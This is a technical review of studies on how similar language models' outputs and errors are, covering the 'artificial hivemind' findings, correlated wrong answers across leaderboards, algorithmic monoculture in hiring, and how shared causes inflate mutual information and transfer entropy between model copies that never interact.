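In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026) asked how similar two responses to the same prompt are when they express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. They used the original authors' shared responses from 43 models. In one method, they clustered the responses to 50 prompts by embedding and compared responses from different clusters. In the other, they had Claude Fable 5 read responses to 15 prompts and assign each a core idea.

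The median similarity of these different-idea pairs was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, and 32% and 20% of them, respectively, scored above 0.8. Two responses can therefore score above 0.8 without expressing the same idea. Still, the 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues reported is 1.9 times the share from the first method and 3.1 times the share from the second, so the effect remains under this stricter comparison.

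This residual effect is hard to interpret. The different-idea pairs come from models, so if models share a writing style, the baseline includes that style and may hide some of the homogeneity. But the baseline also excludes pairs that express the same idea, and people repeat each other's ideas too, so human answers might also exceed it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

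They also tested the original paper's best-known example, in which responses to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They collected 750 responses from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses and a weaver in 13.6%, compared with 90.2% and 3.3% in the original paper's data. There was one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two main clusters. The dominant metaphor matters more than the number of clusters to an observer looking for signs of contact, because two random responses from the 750 would both mention a river about 65% of the time.

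Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Across all 12, the average similarity of responses from the same model was 0.805, so on this measure the newer models were about as repetitive as the earlier ones. The strongest rewordings of the prompt, such as telling the model it is a poet known for startling imagery, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly.

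### What counts as similar, and compared with what

Two copies can be nearly identical by one measure and quite different by another. All 1,000 Feynman texts open with the same 102 tokens, but the most common text appeared only 78 times, so two of them match in full less than 8% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues found that after post-training, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 wrote stories with a more varied vocabulary (the score rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but more similar content (the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

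One-word answers can be compared without an embedding, although they don't measure style or reasoning. Parikh found that Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, and averaged about 1.6 different answers per eight runs. These figures need to be measured separately for each version of a model. One version of DeepSeek's V3 model gave the same answer all eight times for 35 of the 96 prompts, while a later version built on the same base did so for only 7.

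*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models' responses with human answers to the same prompts, using a public collection of prompts and replies written by volunteers. The researchers selected 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with about three human answers, and drew 50 responses to each from 23 open-weight models. The table shows their averages beside the medians from Schaeffer and colleagues. Both groups used the same embedding model, but they studied different prompts and language models, so small differences between the two sets of figures mean little.

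| Responses compared | Cosine similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different ideas, from models | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

Two responses from one model were 0.20 more similar than responses from two people. About half of this gap also appeared between different models, and the other half appeared only when both responses came from the same model. The models wrote about four times as much as the people, but cutting every text to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between one model and different people. That gap also appeared with two other embedding models and with a count of shared four-character sequences. Davey and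 colleagues did not repeat these checks for the comparison between different models. They compared one model with several people rather than one person, because a person asked the same question 50 times would remember earlier answers.

Other comparisons with people also suggest that models' open-ended choices are more alike. Parikh compared models' answers with the first answers that American undergraduates gave in a study from about 2004. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For trees, oak made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of the students'. The students were listing as many examples as they could, so the tasks were not identical. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' responses to creativity tests were more alike than people's, even after accounting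 for differences in response structure.

Models are not always more uniform than people. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models on survey questions and compared the collision probability with how often two human respondents from the same demographic group agreed. For three of the models, the collision probability was typically 1.6 to 2.9 times the human agreement rate. On programming problems, however, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and the programs from two Qwen models were less alike than programs by human programmers. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human survey answers, all four models came within 10% of the human agreement rate on the survey questions.

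Comparing copies' answers with those of humans and other models helps show whether the copies are unusually alike, but not whether they have influenced one another. If two copies that exchange messages have a similarity score of 0.86, and isolated copies given the same prompts also score 0.86, the score gives no evidence of influence, even if human answers score much lower.

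## Correlated errors across models and algorithmic monoculture

An operator who wants more independent answers than copies of one model can give might use models from several companies. These models don't share weights, but they still receive the same question and may have learned from much of the same text. Their answers may therefore still be correlated, and the extent of the correlation has to be measured.

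Errors are better evidence of correlation between models than agreement is, because the correct answer is itself a common cause of agreement. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, are both right on 81% of questions, so they agree at least that often. The correct answer can't explain why two models give the same wrong answer. If a question has three wrong options and two models each pick one independently at random, they pick the same one a third of the time. Researchers can check whether models fail on the same questions, and whether they give the same wrong answer when they do.

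### Matching wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On HELM they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded the chance rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

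In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

A regression estimated that, on Hugging Face, models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6. On HELM, the baseline was 60%, and a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Most of the agreement above chance therefore also appears between models from different companies. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, especially when both models in a pair were accurate.

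Models from different companies can also be closely related. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. Using both would have added almost no variety.

### Are some wrong answers simply more tempting?

Random choice is a weak null model for exam questions, because exam writers often include a wrong option that matches a common mistake. Suppose that one of three wrong options attracts 76% of wrong answers and the other two attract 12% each. Two test-takers who err independently then choose the same wrong option with probability 0.76² + 0.12² + 0.12², or about 61%. This is roughly the HELM figure, even though the test-takers have only the question in common.

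Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and that more accurate models may be more likely to choose them. This might also explain part of the link with accuracy, since a better model may rule out the absurd options and err only by choosing the plausible one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even higher agreement. When several of its 15 models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which the paper attributes partly to attractive wrong options.

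Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on the same two leaderboards. They used a model from educational testing called item response theory. It gives the probability that model j handles item i correctly as

P(correct) = Φ(a(i) × θ(j) + d(i)),

where θ(j) is the model's ability, d(i) is how easy the item is, a(i) is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Each answer option counted as a separate item, and a model handled a wrong option correctly by not choosing it. A tempting wrong option was therefore a hard item. Jo and colleagues then subtracted these probabilities from the actual results and correlated what was left between pairs of models.

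Allowing questions to differ in difficulty greatly reduced the correlations, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Under this null model, much of the correlation that earlier work attributed to similarity between models could come from differences in question difficulty.

However, the analysis estimates difficulty from the same models whose similarity it is testing. If every model in the sample fails on the same items, those items will look hard, and the excess correlation will disappear. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared among those same models as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a null model with enough hidden features can reproduce any pattern of right and wrong answers while treating the models as independent. Low excess correlation may therefore mean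 that the null model already includes the models' similarity.

Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right for HELM. The Hugging Face data were more informative. When the analysis allowed for two kinds of ability, the models split into two clusters, which matched developers and model families better than they matched overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the similarity among the Hugging Face models comes from how people built them.

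Measuring difficulty independently of the models avoids part of this problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the majority label served as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

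Kohli sorted the pairs into three groups by how much the people had disagreed, then simulated judges that voted independently with each model's error rate in each group. Majority votes of these simulated judges were right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real models. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three.

Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because models can misjudge a pair that people find clear. The models may also have applied the labels differently from the people. "Contradiction" was the correct label for 16.5% of pairs, but the models wrongly chose it in 51% of their errors on pairs that every model got wrong. This shared tendency comes from the models rather than from any single question.

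Models can make the same errors because they were trained similarly or because a question has a wrong answer that seems right. An operator could correct errors from similar training by adding models that were trained differently, but a wrong answer that misleads almost any reader will also mislead a varied group of models.

### A measure that uses probabilities

Comparing only the chosen answers discards information. A model that gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 is almost identical to one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49, yet their top choices differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that uses the full probabilities. For each question it calculates the chance that two separately drawn answers match, by the same sum of products that applies to two copies with different contexts.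 The average over all questions is the observed agreement, O. The measure is

κ = (O − E) / (1 − E),

where E is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. If the two models give the correct option average probabilities of m1 and m2, and every question has k options,

E = m1 × m2 + (1 − m1) × (1 − m2) / (k − 1).

A CAPA value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Unlike a simple count of shared failures, CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

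Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they judged that question difficulty did not explain the trend.

This check doesn't rule out tempting options as an explanation, because the formula for E spreads the probability of error evenly over the wrong answers. Suppose that on every four-option question, two models each give the correct option a probability of 0.6 and the same tempting wrong option 0.4. Then O is 0.52, E is about 0.41 and κ is about 0.18, even if the wrong option would have tempted anyone.

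The measure also helped predict how models grade one another. When nine models marked free-text answers from a larger set of models, each gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Shared mistakes can raise scores without any favouritism, as Kim and colleagues showed by using one model's answers as the marking key for the others. When a candidate made the same mistake as the key, the mistake was marked correct, so most models less accurate than the key received inflated scores.

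### Why forecast errors correlate even without shared mistakes

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 in the three pairs of models, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like one oracle with some noise.

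However, the calculation subtracts the same outcome from every forecast, and this alone makes the errors correlate. Suppose many events each have a true probability of 30%, and two perfect forecasters both say 30% every time. Both have an error of −0.7 when an event happens and +0.3 when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 1 although neither forecaster has made a mistake.

Forecasters whose mistakes are unrelated show the same effect. Suppose that for each of these events, each forecaster separately tosses a coin and says either 10% or 50%. Their forecasts have no correlation at all. But if V is the variance of the outcomes around their true probabilities and s² is the variance of each forecaster's own mistakes, the correlation of their errors is

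V / (V + s²) = 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.04) = 0.84.

This is higher than the value for the three language models.

Spiro's other figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 0.77 could arise in this way. The Metaculus community's average squared error on the same questions was 0.084. This includes both the unavoidable uncertainty of the events and the community's own mistakes, so V was at most 0.084. The variance of the models' errors was about 0.16. With that variance, even forecasters whose mistakes were unrelated would have an error correlation above zero, though at most about 0.52, so zero is the wrong baseline. The observed value is well above 0.52, so the models probably do share mistakes, or all lacked news that the community had.

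The estimate assumes that the outcomes weren't in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as possible exceptions because all three models had been confident and correct. The mean correlation without those questions was 0.78. The résumé test has a related weakness. Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings, so if the human rater misjudged a résumé, both models would appear to err in the same direction.

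Spiro also looked for influence of models on people, using 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. After the launch, the community's forecasts tended to move towards the models' forecasts (correlation 0.20). They also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as forecasts usually do when news arrives. In a regression that included the outcomes, the models' forecasts had no clear effect. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it does not rule out some influence.

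### The effective number of independent voices

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging. If n forecasters' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average of m independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voices,

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

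For three models with ρ = 0.77, the effective number of models, m, is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 1.3. Spiro gives the effective number for the three models as about 1.3, but that is the limit for large n.

The formula assumes all errors have the same variance and all pairs of errors have the same correlation, which *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calls exchangeable errors. It applies to averages, so it does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. It also leaves out any bias the models share, which averaging does not reduce.

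The result also depends on what counts as an error. Three of the coin-tossing forecasters, with an error correlation of 0.84, would count as 1.1 voices. Yet averaging their forecasts would remove two thirds of the variance due to their own mistakes, just as it would for any three independent forecasters. The count is low because their errors also include the uncertainty of the event, which averaging cannot remove. The figure of 1.2 for the language models likewise understates how many separate opinions they provide.

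Tasks with fixed answers largely avoid this problem. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' rough numerical estimates of unfamiliar quantities had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Removing questions with suspect answer keys made little difference.

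That paper also separates the question's contribution to the correlation from any further dependence. After the average estimate for each question and run was subtracted, estimates within a team had correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, so one estimate gave almost no information about another once the question was fixed. Separate sampling without messages should produce this result, even though the estimates were strongly correlated across questions.

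Choosing models from different families reduces error correlation in some tests and hardly at all in others. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 vision-language models had an average error correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Kohli found a smaller difference, 0.44 compared with 0.39, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. For the numerical estimates, models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models of different families. A mixed group may still be better than copies, since ten ratings from one model were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025). However, these tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

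The effective number of independent models also depends on the formula used. *Hidden Clones* reports 2.86 for its 17 models, using a method that counts the separate patterns in their errors. With a correlation of 0.53 or more, the formula for averages gives at most 1.8 for the same number of models.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. The term comes from an analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock like crop disease, and even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

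In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. They hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that its competitor can also use. The evaluators make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two equally ordinary.

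| Position of the excellent candidate | Firm's own evaluator | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 60% |
| Second | 30% | 21% |
| Last | 20% | 19% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so they miss the excellent one only when the algorithm ranks her last. One of them hires her 81% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the first firm misses her 50% of the time. The second firm then misses her only if its own evaluator ranks her below the other remaining candidate. The chance of this is 35%, which is the 20% of cases in which she is last plus half of the 30% in which she is second. Both firms therefore miss her 17.5% of the time, and one of them hires her 82.5% of the time.

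Both firms would therefore do better if they kept their own evaluators, but each has a reason to switch to the algorithm. If the other firm uses its own evaluator, switching raises a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate from about 41% to 48%. If the other firm already uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 38% to 40.5%. So both firms adopt the algorithm, and each has a 40.5% chance instead of the roughly 41% it would have had if neither had switched.

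Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions, but the loss may be small. In one of their examples, total quality was about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's expected benefit fell from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect disappears under one standard model of ranking errors, and under another a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

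### When systems share only components

Firms that buy different systems may still rely on the same training data or the same underlying model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the term monoculture to such cases. Their component-sharing hypothesis states that systems with common components will more often fail the same people. They measured this with the ratio

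H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates).

If two systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are independent, we would expect both to fail the same 1% of people. If both instead fail the same 4%, H is 4, because the observed rate is four times the expected rate.

Like the leaderboard comparisons, this ratio can exceed 1 because some cases are harder than others. Bommasani and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing different amounts of sharing on the same data. They trained simple models to make two or three different predictions about each person, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Models trained on shared records generally failed on the same people more often, although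 overall error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the samples grew.

Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects. For predictions about photographs of faces, the researchers adapted an existing image model called CLIP or trained models from scratch. The models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than those built on CLIP, contrary to the researchers' expectations. One possible reason is that the models trained from scratch had seen only one collection of celebrity photographs and had all learned its peculiarities, whereas CLIP had learned from a much wider set of images. Among the models built on CLIP, those that kept its weights unchanged and added a simple final layer shared more failures than those that adjusted all the weights. The same was true of text models built on the language model RoBERTa.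 Knowing which components two systems share therefore doesn't reliably predict how similar their errors will be.

### Twenty employers that never confer

Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate a job market. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest, and all firms had the same job description. If 20 firms chose applicants independently and at random, an applicant would receive no interview with probability (1 − 0.25)²⁰, or about 0.3%. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% of applicants received no interview. If all the firms had used one model that ranked applicants the same way each time, the figure would have been 75%.

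The simulated firms exchanged no information, but they had the same résumés, the same job description and models that produced similar judgements. So an auditor who saw only the decisions would find far more joint rejections than independent decisions would produce, and a rejected applicant might suspect a blacklist.

The 0.3% figure is a baseline for random choice, not for 20 separate human recruiters. If every recruiter correctly saw that a fifth of applicants lacked a required qualification and chose at random among the rest, each remaining applicant would have a 31% chance of an interview at each firm, and almost all of them would get at least one. About 20% of all applicants would still be shut out, the same share as in the simulation with language models. Kim and colleagues accept that some exclusion may be justified if some résumés are a poor fit. To measure how much exclusion the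 models add, an auditor would need human recruiters to rank the same résumés separately.

### The case against the monoculture objection

Several firms can interview the same person, but only one can hire her. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that this difference undermines the most common objection to monoculture, that it shuts people out of work. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on hiring.) If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether firms use one algorithm or many. If the first firm rejects a candidate, she may be the next firm's best remaining choice, even if both use the same ranking.

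In their example, two firms hire one after the other from three candidates. A given candidate is left out in 2 of the 6 possible rankings if the firms share one, and in 12 of the 36 possible combinations if they use separate rankings, so the chance is one third either way. A candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can still be left out if the algorithms disagree about who is first.

This argument does not contradict the interview simulation, where the number of people with at least one interview could vary. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an interview is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job, though they accept that it may provide practice or encouragement. They also concede that the argument depends on limited places. One actor could win every film award, so a shared ranking of actors could exclude more people.

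Kim and colleagues simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one job, and found that monoculture had some advantages for applicants. When all firms used one model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants could choose among many offers. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired, compared with seven times as likely under random choice, so people with time to apply widely had less of an advantage. But firms were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. Firms did best on this measure when they used the most recent models from several companies, although these were more alike than randomly chosen models.

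Hedden and Raghavan also question the case for using many algorithms, which often assumes that the algorithms make independent errors. That assumption is implausible if the algorithms learn from overlapping data. The evidence on correlated errors supports them, since it shows that a market with many suppliers may have few independent judgements to lose. They add that firms could combine several algorithms into one and all use the combination. In their simulations, such a combination chose better candidates than separate algorithms did, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Building the combination might be impractical, because someone would first have to develop all the separate algorithms.

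Hedden and Raghavan find an objection about learning more convincing. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a run of bad luck can make everyone abandon the better option for good. Separate groups with separate records are less likely to all make that mistake. In simulations, separate groups identified the better option more often, and Hedden and Raghavan proved that this holds over a long enough period. They expect the problem to be milder in practice, because large platforms deliberately try out uncertain options and people do not always follow recommendations.

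## How a shared cause inflates measures of interaction

Most measures of interaction combine outputs from many prompts or steps and test how closely the copies' outputs vary together. The outputs of isolated copies also vary together whenever something the copies share changes, so such a measure can be well above zero even though no copy has affected another.

### Pooling different prompts

Suppose two isolated copies answer a set of yes-or-no prompts. On half the prompts each copy answers yes with probability 0.9, and on the other half with probability 0.1. On a prompt of the first kind, both answer yes with probability 0.81 and both answer no with probability 0.01. On the second kind these two figures swap. Averaging over the whole set gives these probabilities:

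| | B answers yes | B answers no |
|---|---|---|
| A answers yes | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| A answers no | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The copies agree 82% of the time. Each answers yes half the time overall, so independent answers would agree only 50% of the time. The correlation is (0.41 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.64, and the mutual information is

0.82 × log2(0.41/0.25) + 0.18 × log2(0.09/0.25) ≈ 0.32 bits.

Within either kind of prompt, the answers are independent and the mutual information is zero. All 0.32 bits come from pooling the two kinds.

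The same happens with any mixture of prompts. Let p(x) be the probability that a copy answers yes to prompt x, and count yes as 1 and no as 0. For isolated copies, the covariance of their answers across all the prompts equals the variance of p(x). In the example, p(x) is always 0.4 away from its average of 0.5, so the covariance is 0.4², or 0.16. A researcher can therefore increase the apparent interaction just by adding prompts with obvious answers, some yes and some no.

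The mutual information that shared prompts create between two isolated copies' answers cannot exceed the mutual information between one copy's answer and the prompt, which is about 0.53 bits here. If the copies' answers shared 0.7 bits, something besides the prompts would have to contribute, although it could be another common cause rather than interaction.

### Repeating one prompt

If a researcher runs the same prompt many times, p(x) does not vary, so the covariance between isolated copies is zero. The copies can still agree often. If each answers yes with probability 0.9, they agree on 82% of runs, the same rate as in the mixed set, where the answers were dependent.

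Neuroscientists call these two kinds of correlation *signal correlation* and *noise correlation*. *Encoding of Naturalistic Stimuli by Local Field Potential Spectra* explains that signal correlation compares average responses across different stimuli, while noise correlation compares the departures from those averages when the stimulus stays the same. Pooling prompts produces signal correlation, but only noise correlation could be evidence of a connection. However, *Incremental Mutual Information* warns that noise correlation mixes the connection between two cells with timing patterns unrelated to the stimulus. Repeated runs of one prompt can have a similar problem if something else changes between runs, such as the date in the instructions or the model version.

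### Transfer entropy between isolated copies

Mutual information has no direction, so researchers who want to know which agent affects which often use transfer entropy. As Schreiber defined it in *Measuring Information Transfer*, it measures how much A's past improves a prediction of B's next output beyond what B's own past provides:

T(A→B) = Σ P(b′, b, a) × log2 [ P(b′ | b, a) / P(b′ | b) ],

where b′ is B's next output, b is B's past and a is A's past. Schreiber proposed it because mutual information, even with a time delay, can't distinguish an exchange of information from a shared history or input.

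A shared cause can inflate transfer entropy in the same way. Suppose a data feed produces a new random bit at every step. The bit reaches copy A at once and copy B one step later, perhaps because B uses a slower tool. Each copy outputs the bit it receives with probability 0.9 and the opposite bit otherwise. B's next output then matches A's last output with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. B's past outputs don't help predict its next one, because every bit is new. The probabilities are the same as in the table above, so transfer entropy is 0.32 bits per step from A to B and zero from B to A. An observer would conclude that B follows A, although the copies have never been in contact.

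A shared cause can make two processes appear to interact, which *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) calls the common driver effect. If one source reaches two processes with different delays, information appears to pass from the process that receives it earlier to the one that receives it later. According to *A Graph Algorithmic Approach to Separate Direct from Indirect Neural Interactions* (2015), analysing signals two at a time has produced false links in both simulations and recordings of nerve cells.

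A common cause can also produce transfer entropy without any delay. Suppose an operator gives both copies the same hidden instruction for a whole session. The instruction makes each copy answer yes 90% of the time in half the sessions and 10% of the time in the other half. B's last answer is an unreliable clue to the instruction, so A's last answer adds information about it. If the analyst uses only the most recent answer from each copy, transfer entropy is about 0.09 bits in both directions. Using more of B's past reduces this figure, because a long run of B's answers reveals the instruction almost completely. A longer history does not reduce the transfer entropy produced by the delayed bits, because B's past never reveals them.

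In a recording of a sleeping patient with apnoea, Schreiber found higher transfer entropy from heart rate to breathing than from breathing to heart rate, but noted that both could be responding to an external trigger.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) adapts transfer entropy to conversations. A language model calculates how probable a speaker's message is with and without access to the other speaker's earlier messages. The transfer is the average difference in log probability. In 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, it averaged 1.70 bits per token from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 bits per token in the opposite direction.

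Goodall and colleagues state that a causal reading requires that there be no hidden confounders, such as a shared topic or context. Otherwise, they recommend calling the result "directed predictive coupling". Copies of a model can easily violate this condition. If two copies have read the same private document and A quotes it first, A's message will make B's next message easier to predict even if B never receives A's message.

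One experiment by Goodall and colleagues may contain a small effect of this kind. They had GPT-5-nano write 3,000 conversations between speakers with flexible or rigid thinking styles. Transfer from flexible speakers was 0.538 when the other speaker was also flexible and 0.513 when the other was rigid. Transfer from rigid speakers was also slightly higher when the styles matched, at 0.472 compared with 0.450. Goodall and colleagues interpret the pattern as flexible speakers having a stronger effect on flexible partners. But a shared style could also make one speaker's words a better predictor of the other's, without any additional influence.

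### Does transfer entropy measure a flow of information?

Transfer entropy is hard to interpret even without a common cause. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) shows this with two examples, restated here in terms of agents. In the first, A answers yes or no at random. B repeats its own previous answer if A's last answer was no, and switches if it was yes. B's next answer can't be predicted better than chance from A's past alone or B's past alone, but the two together determine it completely. The transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit. James and colleagues object that this bit comes from A and B jointly, so calling it a flow from A overestimates the flow.

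In the second example, A and B both answer at random, and a third agent, C, then answers yes only if their answers differed. Changing either answer alone would change C's, yet the transfer entropy from A to C and from B to C is zero. If the calculation for A also includes B's past, and the calculation for B includes A's, each gives 1 bit. These add up to 2 bits, although C's answer contains only 1.

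The first example is less damaging if the question is only whether A influences B, since changing A's answer does change B's. The second is more serious because examining agents in pairs would miss the influence. James and colleagues accept that transfer entropy measures reduced uncertainty and reject only its interpretation as a flow of information. Measures of synergy, meaning information that several agents provide only jointly, are designed for cases like the second, but a common cause can affect them too. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, advise researchers who report synergy to rule out shared experimental cues.

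### Convergence without contact

Copies that revise their answers separately can look like a group reaching consensus. Suppose three isolated copies choose between two answers, and each starts with either one at random. In every round, a copy with the less favoured answer switches with probability 0.3, and a copy with the favoured answer switches with probability 0.03. The expected share with the favoured answer after t rounds is

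s(t) = 0.909 − 0.409 × 0.67^t,

and all three agree with probability s³ + (1 − s)³. This probability rises from 25% at the start to 63% after five rounds and eventually to 75%. In every round, however, the copies' answers are independent of one another. They converge because the same weights pull each of them towards the same answer.

Every copy gives the favoured answer more often in late rounds, so an analyst who pools the rounds will also find a positive correlation between the copies' answers. British bread prices and Venetian water levels similarly correlate because both rose over time.

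Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, observed such convergence in three small open models. Three copies of one model answered a question and then revised their answers over 12 rounds. In one condition the copies read each other's responses, and in the other each copy saw only its own. On questions where the three first answers had not all matched, about 36% of the isolated groups were unanimous by round 12, compared with 94% to 99% of the groups that communicated. Communication had a large effect, but someone who saw only the communicating groups would attribute all of their agreement to it, even though more than a third of the isolated groups also became unanimous.

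Choosing questions on which the copies first disagreed may have contributed to the 36%. Suppose each copy gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. Three copies will then all agree 52% of the time. If a researcher keeps only the groups that disagreed and asks those copies the question again without showing them their first answers, 52% of the groups will agree the second time. Agreement has risen from zero to 52%, although no copy's tendencies have changed. The copies in the experiment could see their own earlier answers, so this calculation doesn't give the size of the effect there.

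Batra and colleagues also calculated the effective number of independent voters from the correlation between copies' correctness across questions. By round 12 it was 1.02 to 1.07 for communicating groups and 1.70 to 2.10 for isolated groups. The isolated figures correspond to correlations of about 0.21 to 0.38, so comparing the communicating groups with three independent voters would exaggerate how much the messages reduced independence.

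Output format can also be a shared cause. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* measured how far each agent's answer moved from one round to the next and compared this with the movement in isolated agents. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, communication appeared to reduce movement by 97%, and in some runs all five agents gave identical numbers. The model had to answer in a fixed data format with its reasoning switched off, and the paper attributes most of the reduction to these restrictions rather than to social influence.

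### Conditioning on the shared cause

The formal remedy is to calculate the measure separately for each value of the common cause and then average the results. For a common cause Z, the conditional mutual information is

I(A; B | Z) = Σ P(z) × Σ P(a, b | z) × log2 [ P(a, b | z) / (P(a | z) × P(b | z)) ].

For the two kinds of yes-or-no prompt, this is zero. Transfer entropy needs the same correction: Z is added to the conditions in both probabilities. In the example of the delayed bit, Z must be the bit that A received in the previous step. Conditioning on the newest bit instead would remove none of the 0.32 bits.

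Conditioning on the shared cause works only if someone has recorded that cause accurately. If the log lists the wrong kind of prompt 10% of the time, about 0.09 of the 0.32 bits remain after conditioning. An analyst could easily mistake this remainder for a weak interaction.

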